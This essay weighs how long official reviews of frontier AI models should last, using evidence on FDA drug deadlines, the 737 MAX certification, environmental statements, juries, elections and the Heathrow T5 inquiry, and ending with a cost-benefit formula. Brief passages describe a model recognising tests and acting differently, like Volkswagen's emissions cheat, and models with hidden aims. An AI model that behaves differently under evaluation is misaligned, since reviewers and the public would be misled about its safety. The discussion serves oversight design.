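The deadlines clearly changed when the FDA made its decisions. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) studied 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 and estimated the monthly chance that a drug still under review would be approved. For priority drugs after 1992, that chance was about eight times as high in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in the fourth. By the eighth month it had dropped to about a twelfth of its peak. There was no such peak before the law.

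### Were last-minute approvals worse?

*Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) had already examined whether the rush did any harm. It compared later safety problems among drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with those among drugs approved at other times. The 2012 study repeated the comparison with 337 drugs, adjusting for the disease, the year, priority status, the number of drugs already approved for the same disease and the company's record of approvals.

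The table gives odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that last-minute approvals fared the same as the others.

| What happened to the drug later | 2008 study | 2012 study |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn for safety reasons | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| New boxed warning, the most serious kind on a US label | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| A dosage form discontinued | 3.3 | 1.5 (could be chance) |

If 2 in 100 other drugs were withdrawn, for example, an odds ratio of 6.9 would mean that about 12 in 100 drugs approved just before a deadline were withdrawn. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate is very imprecise. The standard error in the 2012 study gives a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of about 1.5 to 32.

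Within months, Clark Nardinelli and two other FDA officials challenged the data behind the 2008 result and reported that they could not reproduce the link from the agency's own records. FDA staff returned to the question in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017), which examined 219 drugs submitted from November 1997 onwards and launched before the end of 2009. By July 2016, 11 of these had left the market for safety reasons and 30 had received new boxed warnings. Neither how close the approval came to the deadline nor the size of the clinical trials predicted either outcome.

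The FDA team found that priority drugs were 3.5 times as likely to receive a boxed warning later. This isn't good evidence that a six-month review is too short. The team pointed out that doctors accept more risk from drugs for serious conditions, as Mezher (2017) reported in *FDA Officials*. Priority drugs also tend to help patients more. *Special FDA designations for drug development* cites a median gain of 0.175 quality-adjusted life years, or roughly 64 days in full health, compared with less than three days for drugs under standard review.

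It's hard to tell which side is right. Nardinelli and one of his 2008 co-authors also worked on the 2017 study, so the agency's staff were partly defending their own record. With only 11 withdrawals, the result could change if a few drugs fell on the other side of the line. On the other side of the dispute, Carpenter led both studies that found the effect, and there may be another explanation for it. A drug with worrying data may keep reviewers busy until the deadline and later cause problems because of its own risks, not because the review was rushed. His team tried to address this by matching similar drugs and by comparing last-minute approvals with approvals at the same stage before deadlines existed. The link remained, but matching can't account for concerns that reviewers never wrote down.

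Other data make it fairly likely that deadlines have some real effect. Among new drugs and biological treatments approved from 2001 to 2010, those approved near a deadline had about 1.9 times as many later safety events as the rest. Cohen and colleagues found a similar pattern around dates that carry no formal deadline. Across the United States, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea, regulators made 18.6% of their approvals in December, compared with the 8.3% expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose in the week before the Lunar New Year, but only in the Asian countries.

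The drugs approved in these surges later had more reported hospitalisations and deaths, even after adjustments for the disease, the market and priority status. The increase was largest for drugs approved in Decembers that followed a slow year. Cohen and colleagues estimated 1,400 to 9,000 extra deaths a year, but reports of side effects are incomplete and biased. They also could not measure how many patients gained from getting a drug earlier, so they left open whether the rush did harm overall.

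### What a longer drug review could have caught

These studies compare decisions made near a deadline with decisions made at other times, rather than long deadlines with short ones, so they can't show whether ten months is better than six. The drugs that the FDA approved fastest, in under 200 days, had fewer than half as many later safety events as the others, presumably because the easy cases finish early.

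The studies give better evidence about which work is rushed or skipped near a deadline. FDA staff told government inspectors in 2003 that they had too little time to consult outside advisers and that they rushed the wording of labels, which doctors use to prescribe drugs safely. Carpenter and colleagues found that advisory committees reviewed fewer drugs after the deadlines took effect. In the last stage of an AI review, reviewers interpret odd results and check the developer's repairs. If they spend the whole access period running tests, they could have to rush this work as much in a 90-day review as in a 30-day one.

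Cohen and colleagues suggest a "holding tank" to reduce the damage from a rush, in which some of the drugs approved in a busy period get a second review before final approval. An AI agency could do something similar with decisions it makes in the last few days before a deadline. The second review would delay only some models, which seems better than lengthening every review because a few are rushed at the end.

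A longer review would still miss many problems. Of 560 new drugs and biological treatments approved between 2001 and 2019, 23.2% later had a safety action such as a withdrawal or a stronger boxed warning, according to AJMC, a trade journal. For those approved in the first decade of the century, the first safety event typically came 4.2 years after approval. Even if nobody in a trial of 3,000 people suffers a particular side effect, its true rate could be one in a thousand, and studying the results for another six months adds no patients. Schick and colleagues concluded that the later problems may not have been visible in the data reviewers had. The FDA handles this partly by continuing to collect reports after approval.

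### The five-year review of the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing applied in January 2012 for approval of the 737 MAX, an updated version of an airliner from the 1960s. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified it in March 2017. In October 2018 and March 2019, two of the new planes crashed, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor set off MCAS, software that automatically pushed the plane's nose down, and the pilots could not regain control.

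Five years is far longer than anyone has proposed for reviewing an AI model, so the review probably didn't fail for lack of time. The inquiries mostly blamed the FAA's lack of knowledge. The agency lets a manufacturer's employees do much of the certification on its behalf. By November 2016 it had handed 79 of the project's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. An international panel of regulators reported in October 2019 that FAA staff had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

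Some of the missing information was decisive. Boeing originally designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. The FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know about this change, and they agreed that Boeing could leave MCAS out of the manual. The House of Representatives' transportation committee also found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react to a false activation in a simulator. A delay that long could be catastrophic in a real flight, and Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test result.

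A sixth year of review would have helped only if someone had used it to ask Boeing about the redesign, because the papers FAA staff were reading described the weaker version of MCAS. An engineer who could search Boeing's simulator records might have found the ten-second test in an afternoon. This case and David Rein's work inside Anthropic are both strong arguments for giving reviewers access to a company's internal records.

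In January 2020, an expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary judged that the FAA's delegation system was basically sound. Commercial flying had become extremely safe under that system, and the FAA could not hire enough engineers to check every part of every plane. AI reviewers are in the same position when they use a developer's own test results to decide which tests to repeat. The MAX case suggests that they should at least find out for themselves what has changed since the developer ran those tests.

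Time pressure played a part, but it came from the market. Boeing was trying to catch up with Airbus, which had launched a more efficient competitor, and the House committee described strong pressure to keep the project on schedule and avoid costly simulator training for pilots. A longer official review doesn't remove such pressure, and may increase it for a company that is losing orders every month.

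### Long environmental statements

A 1970 law requires US agencies to study the likely environmental effects of a project, such as a highway or a pipeline, before approving it. If the effects are significant, the agency must write an environmental impact statement, publish a draft, answer public comments and explain its final decision. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality calculated that statements finished between 2010 and 2018 took an average of 4.5 years and a median of 3.5. Final statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages.

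In 2023 Congress gave agencies two years and 150 pages for an environmental impact statement, or 300 pages if the project is extraordinarily complex. Citations and appendices don't count toward the page limit, so an agency can meet it by moving material into an appendix. It can also extend the two-year deadline if it consults the applicant first. If it misses the deadline without an extension, the applicant can ask a court to set a new one, but the project does not go ahead automatically. AI legislation could take the same approach, which falls between releasing a model automatically when the deadline passes and letting officials delay it indefinitely.

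Little is known about whether longer environmental impact statements lead to better decisions. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2014 that agencies had little information on what their environmental reviews cost or achieved. Simply comparing projects with long and short statements would mislead, because the most damaging and controversial projects get the longest ones. Researchers would need to compare similar projects with different lengths of review and score the results, for example by checking predicted pollution against actual pollution.

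Some of the extra length is probably there more to guard against lawsuits than to inform the agency's decision. The Council on Environmental Quality acknowledged in a 1997 study that agencies sometimes tried to write "litigation-proof" documents, which took more time and money without necessarily being better. The agency responsible for reviewing an 88-mile railway in Utah produced a statement of more than 3,600 pages, and an appeals court still found it inadequate. The Supreme Court overturned that ruling in May 2025 and told courts to defer more to agencies on how much detail a statement needs.

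The law also never required agencies to choose the least harmful option. An agency can describe serious damage accurately and approve the project anyway. Defenders reply that officials and applicants often improve a project early because they know a review is coming. That is plausible, but the benefit would then come from knowing that a review will happen, and a longer review wouldn't necessarily increase it. California's rule that AI developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators could work in a similar way.

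A long review can also involve little actual reviewing. In *Evidence-Based Recommendations for Improving National Environmental Policy Act Implementation*, Ruple, Pleune and Heiny (2022) analysed about 41,000 decisions by the US Forest Service. They found that simpler forms of analysis often did not speed up decisions. Delays frequently came from small budgets, staff turnover and waiting for information from applicants. An AI agency with a 90-day deadline and six testers could lose weeks in the same way, and Congress might improve the agency's reviews more by paying for six more testers than by changing the deadline.

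### How well do the comparisons fit AI?

Five questions help to decide how much of this experience applies to a frontier model.

| Question | Drug | Airliner | Building project | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it stay the same during and after review? | Mostly | Can change during review; later design changes need approval | Mostly | Often changes until shortly before release, and afterwards |
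| Do agreed tests and failure data exist? | Yes | Yes, from decades of crashes and near misses | Partly | For some abilities; little failure data |
| Can anyone undo the release? | Sales can stop | Regulators can ground the fleet | Rarely | Yes if the company hosts it, no if people can download it |
| Can it respond to being tested? | No | Not normally | No | Yes |
| How fast do rivals move? | Years | Years | Often no direct rival | Weeks or months |

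**Changes to the product.** A long review suits a drug because patients in year five take the same pill that was tested in the trial. Audits of AI go out of date much faster, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when they change. MCAS shows that a change during a review can be just as dangerous as one after it, so the developer should also have to report changes made during the access window.

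**Tests and failures.** A drug company and the agency reviewing its drug can usually agree before a trial starts on what would count as success. An AI reviewer can measure whether a model breaks into a simulated network, but there is no agreed score at which a model is too dangerous to release, and there are few past disasters to base one on. Longer testing produces more results but doesn't supply that standard. In this respect AI review resembles environmental review, in which an agency can always add another chapter to its report.

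The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash. It had kept the plane flying after the first, although its own analysts had estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The power to undo a release is therefore much more useful if officials decide beforehand what would trigger it. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one like gpt-oss that people have already downloaded, so the case for a long review before release is stronger for downloadable models.

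Unlike a drug, a car can be designed to perform differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Longer testing in the same laboratory would have given the same false result. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess pollution by measuring cars on ordinary roads. A model may learn to recognise tests without anyone programming it to, so its reviewers also need test conditions that it can't easily tell from real use.

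A drug company's patent usually stays in force during a ten-month review, although the delay uses up part of the patent's life. An AI developer could finish a ten-month review with a model that several competitors had already surpassed. The risk of falling behind makes a long review more expensive for the developer without making the model safer.

### Should a regulator have to approve new models?

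Proposals to review software as the FDA reviews drugs predate the current AI models. *An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) proposed a federal agency that could keep certain complex algorithms off the market until it had evidence that they were safe and effective. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out a gradual route to something similar. Companies would first notify the government of very large training runs, then submit a structured argument that each run was acceptably safe, much as builders of nuclear power plants do. Eventually they might need the regulator's approval before starting a run, as is already required for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

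A second approval would come at release. Independent evaluators would test the model, and if the results weren't reassuring, the regulator could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Belfield would select models by the amount of computing used in training, because people often learn what a model can do only after it exists. Governments would enforce the system by letting only companies that accept oversight buy huge numbers of advanced chips.

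The history of drug review supports this better than the analogy with rockets does. Companies pay for years of trials because they can't sell the drug without them, so the FDA's power to refuse affects what evidence they gather long before its own review begins. Under voluntary AI review, a developer can launch even if the evidence is poor. Brundage and colleagues add that oversight of other dangerous technologies often began only after a major disaster, and argue that AI needs more foresight.

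Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer argue in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023) that an FDA-style agency for AI would bring the costs and delays of drug approval to a technology with far more uses than any drug. The same AI model can write a love letter and computer code, so a regulator can't approve it for one specific use, as it would approve a drug for a particular condition and dose. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that licensing will fail as training becomes cheaper, and that until then it will concentrate the industry in a few companies.

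Slow review may change what companies make. Chorniy, Bailey and colleagues, in *Regulatory Review Time and Pharmaceutical R&D*, looked at drugs approved between 1999 and 2005 and found that manufacturers were less likely to develop drugs for diseases where the FDA took longer. An AI developer facing a long wait might also spend less on the reviewed product. Or it might use its best model internally for longer and sell it later, which requiring approval at release would not prevent. The approval before training that Belfield describes would cover that case, but officials would have to judge a model that nobody has built yet.

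Belfield expected the burden to be light, because only a few companies could afford frontier training runs, and each only once or twice a year. That looks optimistic given how often OpenAI has released models recently. Some of those models may have shared a training run, but a regulator reviewing models at release would have had to examine each one. Belfield acknowledged that his scheme would be much less attractive if better algorithms made computing power a poor guide to what a model can do.

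A regulator can also be too lenient or too strict. People can see at once how many drugs an agency has approved, while side effects may take years to appear. Cohen and colleagues think this pushes hurried officials towards approval, especially as companies and patient groups usually want it. An AI regulator would face similar pressure from companies that want to launch and politicians who want to stay ahead of China. But after a serious incident the pressure could reverse, and officials might refuse models that would have done much more good than harm.

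Compulsory approval is easier to justify for dangers that reviewers can already test fairly well, such as help with cyberattacks, than for hidden aims that no agreed test can detect. Even for the testable dangers, an agency needs good information to use a veto well. The FAA had full power to ground the 737 MAX but used it only after two crashes, because it had approved a plane it did not understand. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors with deep access so that the public doesn't have to rely entirely on governments' technical expertise. An approval agency would probably need such auditors too, and enough engineers of its own to notice when the auditors had missed something.

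## What do juries, election campaigns and public inquiries show?

Juries, elections and planning inquiries show that people with no expert training can follow a complicated matter for weeks or months, and that more time sometimes leaves them better informed. But some lose concentration, and many can't take part at all if the process lasts too long. Unlike the officials who review drugs and aircraft, most of these people are new to the subject, and they often have to decide whom to believe or which risks to accept.

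### Jurors in long trials

Fifty-eight civil jury trials in American federal courts lasted more than 20 days in 1985. For *Jury Service in Lengthy Civil Trials*, Cecil, Lind and Bermant (1987) interviewed 180 jurors by telephone to find out how they cope with such trials. Ninety-nine had served in trials of at least 20 days and 81 in trials of one to six days. The researchers matched each long trial with a short one from the same court, with a similar kind of case and the same judge where possible.

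| What jurors reported | Long trials | Short trials |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence was difficult or very difficult | 46% | 29% |
| Their attention wandered at least occasionally | 46% | 24% |
| The judge's final instructions were difficult or very difficult | 30% | 8% |
| It was difficult to understand how to reach a verdict | 49% | 24% |

The last two rows cover only the jurors who took part in deliberations.

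These answers don't prove that length made the jurors perform worse. Long trials contain more evidence, but that evidence may also be harder, and Cecil and colleagues could not separate the two effects. Jurors in a 40-day trial have ten times as many chances to daydream as jurors in a four-day trial, so more of them would admit to it even if everyone concentrated equally well each day. The interviews took place at least two years after most of the trials, and they recorded whether jurors thought they had understood the evidence, not whether they had.

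A jury researcher gave a bleaker account in testimony published by openparliament.ca. The researcher said that some jurors in longer trials clearly paid no attention for long periods, and that it was not unusual to see American jurors asleep. This is one observer's impression, but it fits the laboratory research on attention.

If jurors lose track of large amounts of evidence and judges cope better, the two should disagree on the verdict more often in trials with more evidence. Heuer and Penrod (1994), in *Trial Complexity*, looked for this in 160 real trials. They used judges' answers to a questionnaire to distinguish three kinds of complexity: the complexity of the evidence, the complexity of the law, and the amount of information. None was significantly related to whether judge and jury agreed.

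*Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* reports that the judge and jury agreed in over 70% of more than 300 trials. This is fairly reassuring about juries, although agreement is a weak test of accuracy because both can be wrong. When they disagreed, it was much more often because the jury acquitted someone the judge would have convicted. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because some of those juries may have understood the evidence and wanted stronger proof than the judge did.

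People who review AI models have one big advantage over jurors: they can reread a transcript if their attention drifts. Jurors have to take in evidence as fast as lawyers present it.

### Who can spare the time?

Long trials also change who sits on the jury. Cecil and colleagues found that 22% of jurors in long trials had a college degree, compared with 32% in short ones, and that more of them were unemployed or retired. They also describe jury selection for a trial that the court expected to last more than 200 days. The judge excused 48 of the 84 candidates for hardship. By the end, nobody with managerial, supervisory, scientific or engineering experience was left.

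Time can't easily replace that experience. In a computer industry case that lasted five months, the jury deliberated for 19 days and still could not agree. The foreman told the judge that a qualified juror would have to be a computer technician, a lawyer and an economist at once. (Another juror disagreed and thought the jury had come very close.)

A long AI review could lose its best people in the same way. A virologist with her own laboratory might give a company 30 hours, as many of GPT-4's outside experts did, but not 90 days. If the organisers insist on full-time work throughout, they may end up with whoever is free. They could avoid this by keeping a small permanent team and bringing in specialists for a few days each.

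Serving longer than expected seems to bother people more than serving for a long time. Half of the jurors in long trials said they served much longer than they had expected. Among jurors who said this, 75% would have been willing to serve again, compared with over 95% of those who served for less time than expected. The length of the trial made no clear difference to their willingness. An agency that may extend a 30-day review to 60 days should probably tell its outside experts so at the start.

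### Do longer deliberations produce better verdicts?

People often take a long deliberation as a sign that the jury was careful. *Time to Deliberate* (Brunell, Dave and Morgan, 2007) examines what makes deliberations long, using records of 1,159 trials in Portland, Oregon, from 1973 to 1976. Most earlier research had used mock juries, which usually have to finish within a set time.

Among criminal juries still deliberating, a jury with two charges to consider was an estimated 36% less likely to finish in the next moment than a similar jury with one, and each further charge lowered the rate by the same proportion. Juries also took longer over crimes against people, averaging 136 minutes compared with 110 for other crimes.

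Disagreement slowed juries down as well. Most verdicts in Oregon needed the support of only ten of twelve jurors. Unanimous verdicts took 91 minutes on average, while split verdicts took 133, even though they required fewer jurors to agree. Brunell and colleagues think that most of the unanimous juries agreed from the start, while the others had to argue until they reached ten votes.

So a long deliberation is mostly a sign that the case was complicated or that the jurors disagreed. The records don't show which verdicts were correct. Even if they did, comparing short and long deliberations could mislead, as it could with environmental statements, because harder cases take longer. Juries that deliberated for six hours might have made even more mistakes if someone had stopped them after one hour.

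A time limit can be too short. Brunell and colleagues mention an experiment in which 18 mock juries considered the same case for up to an hour, and none reached agreement. To find out how much time is useful, researchers would have to give similar juries the same case, one with a known answer, under different time limits.

If developers allow more time for reviews of their most worrying models, long and short reviews are hard to compare for the same reason. It would be fairer to compare two teams that tested the same model for different lengths of time.

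### What helps jurors besides time

Courts can help jurors understand a case better without making the trial longer. The Scottish Government's *Methods of conveying information to jurors* reviews experiments on several ways to do it.

Clearer instructions produced some of the largest gains. In one experiment, volunteers watched a film of a complicated attempted murder trial and then answered questions about the law. They got 51% right with the original instructions, 66% with a simplified version, and 80% with a second rewrite.

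Taking notes usually improves memory, especially when the notes have some structure. In a small experiment, 58 people watched a 35-minute trial. Those who took notes in a notebook with a section for each witness remembered significantly more than those who used blank paper. The blank-paper group did only slightly better than people who took no notes.

A full transcript of a one-hour trial helped mock jurors less than taking their own notes did. Both groups remembered the evidence about equally well, but only the note-takers became better at reaching the legally correct result, possibly because the transcript was long and hard to search.

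Jurors also tend to understand a case better if the judge explains the relevant law before the evidence as well as after it. In one experiment, jurors who had heard the law first were more likely to be undecided halfway through, contrary to some lawyers' worry that hearing it early encourages jurors to make up their minds too soon. AI reviewers could similarly agree, before they receive the model, on which results would make them advise against release.

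Most of these experiments used filmed trials of two hours or less, so they can't show whether the benefits last for months. Results from real courts are more mixed. In 67 trials in Wisconsin, jurors who took notes did no better on tests of memory and understanding, but they took the tests without their notes and about two days later on average, so the researchers could easily have missed a benefit. In Heuer and Penrod's 160 trials, jurors took proportionally more notes on the defence case, which comes last, than on the prosecution case, which suggests they weren't giving up as the trial went on.

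Letting jurors ask questions might be particularly useful in complicated cases. Heuer and Penrod found that questions helped with complicated evidence and law more than the other measures they examined did. But in a mock trial that the Scottish Government cites, jurors who could question DNA experts did not understand the evidence any better. Some real jurors are also too intimidated to ask. In a survey at six English courts, 67% of jurors had wanted to ask something during the trial, and only half of those felt they could.

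### Long campaigns and long ballots

Research on elections suggests that voters learn more in long campaigns but decide less carefully near the end of a long ballot.

Stevenson and Vavreck (2000), in *Does Campaign Length Matter?*, compared 113 elections in thirteen democracies. A government usually does better at the polls when the economy is healthy, provided that voters know how healthy it is. The researchers therefore tested whether votes followed the real economic figures more closely after longer campaigns, and found that they did. In shorter campaigns these effects were "mostly absent", according to a passage from their article in Good Authority's *How long is your campaign?*

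The comparison is indirect because it uses votes as a sign of what voters knew. Countries with long campaigns may also differ in other ways, such as how well their newspapers cover the economy. *Do Campaigns Help Voters Learn?* adds some support from surveys in several countries. Voters relied more on basic matters such as the economy and the parties' positions as election day approached, although some learned more than others.

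Evidence from elections to the US House of Representatives is less encouraging. In *Campaign Duration and Election Outcomes*, Panagopoulos (2013) used results from 1994 to 2006 and a 2002 voter survey. He found little evidence that longer campaigns changed the outcome or made the candidates more familiar to voters, although he had expected them to help challengers, who are usually less well known than incumbents.

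One possible explanation is that a national campaign gives people a lot of information while many House races get little coverage, so voters learn almost nothing from an extra month of those races. The time people need may also depend on what they have to judge. Pacific Standard's *Why Are American Elections so Long?* mentions research by Christopher Wlezien and Will Jennings, who found that voters take longer to decide in presidential elections, where they compare individuals, than in parliamentary elections, where they choose between parties.

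If longer election campaigns help because more information reaches voters, a longer AI review would have a similar benefit only if reviewers published information during it. The American government's reviews are currently secret, so the public would know no more after 90 days than after 30.

The finding about long ballots comes from *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour* (Augenblick and Nicholson, 2016), which uses "choice fatigue" for what other researchers call decision fatigue. The study relies on some voters having more local contests on their ballots than others. Two neighbours on different sides of a district boundary may face the same statewide question, one after five other decisions and the other after fifteen. Because the question is identical, any difference in how they respond is more likely to come from its position than its content.

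Voters who had made more decisions were more likely to abstain or take shortcuts, such as choosing the first candidate on the list or voting to keep things as they were. Augenblick and Nicholson estimate that without choice fatigue, there would have been 8% fewer abstentions and 6% of the propositions in their data would have passed instead of failing.

The effect on any single vote is small. In San Diego County between 1992 and 2006, moving a proposition ten places down the ballot added about 1.3 percentage points to the "no" vote and 0.7 points to abstentions. That can only change the result of a very close contest, for example by turning a 49.5% "no" vote into 50.8%. Evidence from Texas and California suggests that fatigue doesn't cause the effects of ballot order, although voters there approved fewer propositions on long ballots than on short ones.

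Both findings can be true because they concern different kinds of length. Stevenson and Vavreck compared campaigns of different lengths, during which voters could read, talk and change their minds. Augenblick and Nicholson compared people who made different numbers of decisions in one sitting. A voter who has followed a campaign for three months can still get bored by the twentieth question on the ballot.

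This is a reason to give a panel reviewing AI models several weeks, and to put only a few decisions on each day's agenda. The organisers could also vary the order of the questions between members, so that the same question doesn't always come last.

Whoever designs the review should also consider what happens if members choose the easiest option. Tired voters tended to favour the status quo, and the Israeli parole judges apparently did too. Under a licensing system, that choice would keep a model off the market, whereas putting off a difficult decision under the American AI Security Act could allow its release.

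### The Heathrow Terminal 5 inquiry

British planning inquiries let members of the public argue against a large project in front of an inspector, who then advises the government. The inquiry into a fifth terminal at London's Heathrow Airport is famous for its length. An earlier inquiry, which considered both Stansted Airport and a fifth terminal at Heathrow, began in September 1981 and sat for 258 days, according to Hansard (1984), the record of Parliament.

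Heathrow's owner, BAA, applied in February 1993 for permission to build Terminal Five. *Heathrow Terminal Five Cleared for Take-Off* (2001) reports that the inquiry opened in May 1995 and sat for a record 525 days. The inspector, Roy Vandermeer, began writing his report in March 1999, and the government approved the terminal in November 2001.

| Stage | Months |
|---|---|
| Application to start of inquiry | 27 |
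| Inquiry | 46 |
| End of inquiry to decision | 32 |
| Total | 105 |

More than half of the 105 months passed before the hearings began or after they ended. Even if the inspector had heard the evidence in half the time, BAA would have waited almost seven years. The delay at the end was foreseen. When the hearings finished, Flight International reported that the inspector was expected to need two years for his report and the government another six to twelve months.

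The inquiry cost its participants more than £83 million in total, of which the private sector paid about £64 million, according to Hansard's *Terminal 5* (2001). The total works out at roughly £158,000 for each sitting day. CMS's *The Heathrow Terminal 5 inquiry*, written by a law firm during the hearings, attributes much of the length to every objector's right to speak and to cross-examine the other side. By then the main parties had submitted over 600 statements and other documents, and members of the public had sent in more than 20,000 written statements.

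Twenty thousand statements show that many people cared, but they don't show what share of those affected had written, or how many were still following the inquiry in its fourth year. Few people could have attended for that long. As with long jury trials, people with a job and no employer willing to pay for their absence would have found it hard to stay to the end. The Independent described a retired railway manager who had come almost daily for 444 days. The opponents worked from a single hotel bedroom, while BAA had filled 26 converted bedrooms with files and computers.

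Objectors could not have planned for the inquiry's length either. *Latest facts and figures on overwhelming opposition to T5*, by the campaign group HACAN, estimated that the inquiry would take two and a half years, but it took almost four.

The hearings brought out damaging information. According to edie's *Heathrow expansion tests UK's sustainable resolve*, BAA admitted that the terminal would cause severe breaches of national air quality standards. The government approved the terminal anyway, but with strict conditions, including a limit on the number of flights to reduce noise. The limit gave people who lived under the flight paths some relief, but we can't tell whether a one-year inquiry would have led to the same limit.

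### What changed after Terminal 5

Even people who were pleased with the result thought the inquiry had taken too long. Estates Gazette's *T5 delays spark planning reform calls* reported that Chris Williams, whose law firm CMS had advised BAA, wanted the government to state national policy more clearly before such inquiries begin. He had an obvious interest in faster approvals, but his point makes sense, because an inspector can't easily settle whether a country needs more flights by listening to arguments about one airport.

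The Planning Act 2008 introduced a system much like the one Williams had asked for, in which the government first publishes a policy statement that makes the main choice for the country. A lawyer explained this in a later case about Heathrow, where the government had chosen a new north-west runway (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2019). The claimants accepted that the government could make such a choice, but they still went to court over it. Deciding the policy first may shorten later hearings, but some of the argument happens earlier instead.

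More recent inquiries have been far shorter. Francis Taylor Building's *Bristol Airport Inquiry Decision* (2022) describes an inquiry of 36 sitting days as one of the longest in recent years. Francis Taylor Building's *Mammoth 16 Week Housing Call-In Inquiry Closing This Week* (2025) covers a 16-week inquiry that was believed to be the longest ever held for a mainly residential scheme. But these projects were smaller than Heathrow's Terminal 5. Bristol's expansion was meant to add two million passengers a year, compared with 20 million for Terminal 5, so the reforms can't explain all of the difference.

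### Should the public have a say before an AI release?

Jurors, voters and people who object at public inquiries mostly judge things no test can measure. A jury decides whether it believes a witness, and people living near an airport say how much noise they will put up with. But if a test shows that an AI model breaks into a simulated network in three of ten attempts, a panel of citizens can't make that figure more accurate by discussing it for another month.

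The comparison works much better for the next question, whether people should accept the risk. The benefits of a new model go mainly to the developer and its customers. A hospital may never have used the model that criminals use to attack it, much as families under a flight path may never use the airport. Expert reviewers can estimate how likely such an attack is, but they have no special authority to accept the risk for the hospital.

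An open inquiry into each new model would be a poor way to consult the public. It would probably take longer than the model stays up to date, and large companies could afford to take part for much longer than anyone else. Reviewers also could not publicly discuss the most dangerous findings, such as exactly how a model helps with a biological weapon.

A citizens' assembly would avoid some of these problems. Its randomly selected members hear from experts, discuss the evidence and make recommendations. Random selection gives a shop assistant the same chance of an invitation as a retired manager. But for the shop assistant to be able to accept, the organisers would need to pay members and keep the meetings reasonably short. Most employed jurors in the study by Cecil and colleagues received full pay from their employers while they served, which may be partly why so few complained that even a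 long trial had disrupted their lives.

The assembly could follow the idea behind the Planning Act and meet once a year, rather than for every release, to discuss which risks are acceptable and what conditions developers should satisfy. Members might accept a model that is good at finding security flaws, for example, on condition that hospitals and power companies get it a month before the public does. Expert reviewers would then check each new model against those conditions, which would add little or no delay to each launch.

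This arrangement would work badly when a model did something the assembly had not considered. In early 2026, few people would have thought to ask an assembly about anything like the attack on Hugging Face. Officials could call the members back, but they would need a temporary rule for the weeks before the meeting.

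## When is a longer review worth the delay?

Another day of review is worth the delay if it is likely to prevent more harm than the delay causes. A citizens' assembly could decide which risks are acceptable, but somebody would still have to weigh these harms for each model.

As a formula, reviewers should continue while

*f* × *h* > *c*,

where *f* is the number of new flaws they can expect to find the next day, *h* is the harm they avert by finding one, and *c* is the cost of delaying the release by a day.

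In the invented example of a model with 30 flaws, the discovery formula gives *f*. After 20 days of testing it is

10 × 0.1 × 0.9²⁰ + 10 × 0.01 × 0.99²⁰ + 10 × 0.001 × 0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.21,

and after 60 days it is about 0.07. A 21st day is therefore worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.21 of the harm that finding one flaw averts, and a 61st only if it costs less than 0.07. If finding a flaw averts $10 million of damage, the limits are $2.1 million and $700,000 a day.

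This assumes that all flaws are equally bad, but the rarest ones may be the worst. Suppose a hard flaw does ten times as much harm as an easy one, and a very hard flaw a hundred times as much. The table shows how much harm each day of testing prevents on average, in units of the harm done by one easy flaw.

| Day of testing | All flaws equally harmful | Rarest flaws worst |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.11 | 3.0 |
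| 21st | 0.21 | 1.9 |
| 61st | 0.07 | 1.5 |

If a day's delay also counts as a loss of 1, reviewers should stop after two days in the first case and after about 180 in the second. The flaws are equally easy to find in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from a guess about how bad the undiscovered flaws are.

A flaw that is hard for reviewers to find may also be hard for attackers to find, which makes it less likely to do its full harm. But a popular model can have far more attackers than reviewers. If 1,000 attackers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a flaw on a given day, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them finds it on the first day.

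Looking only one day ahead can also mislead a review team. If the team spends ten days building a better method, it finds nothing on the first day, and judging by that day alone, it would have to stop. It should instead weigh the delay from the whole plan against the flaws the plan is likely to find. In the earlier example, ten days of building and ten of testing found about 14.5 flaws, or 0.7 per day of review.

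### What a day's delay costs

A day of review counts against a longer review only if it postpones the release. On each day of delay, the developer loses sales and its customers go without the new model's benefits. OpenAI regards sales for cyber defence as a critical revenue stream, according to Fortune (2026), so delaying a model like GPT-6 Astra can be expensive for the company. Society probably loses less, because some customers will buy from a competitor in the meantime, and others will keep using the previous model and miss only the new one's improvements.

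Delaying a release can hurt a company more when it has competitors. Anthropic had planned to take its model Claude Fable 5 out of its subscriptions and charge for it by usage, because it feared running short of computing power. In July 2026 it instead kept the model in its more expensive plans. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, thought that competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had made the original plan untenable. This is one observer's reading, but it suggests that a rival's model can quickly change a company's decisions.

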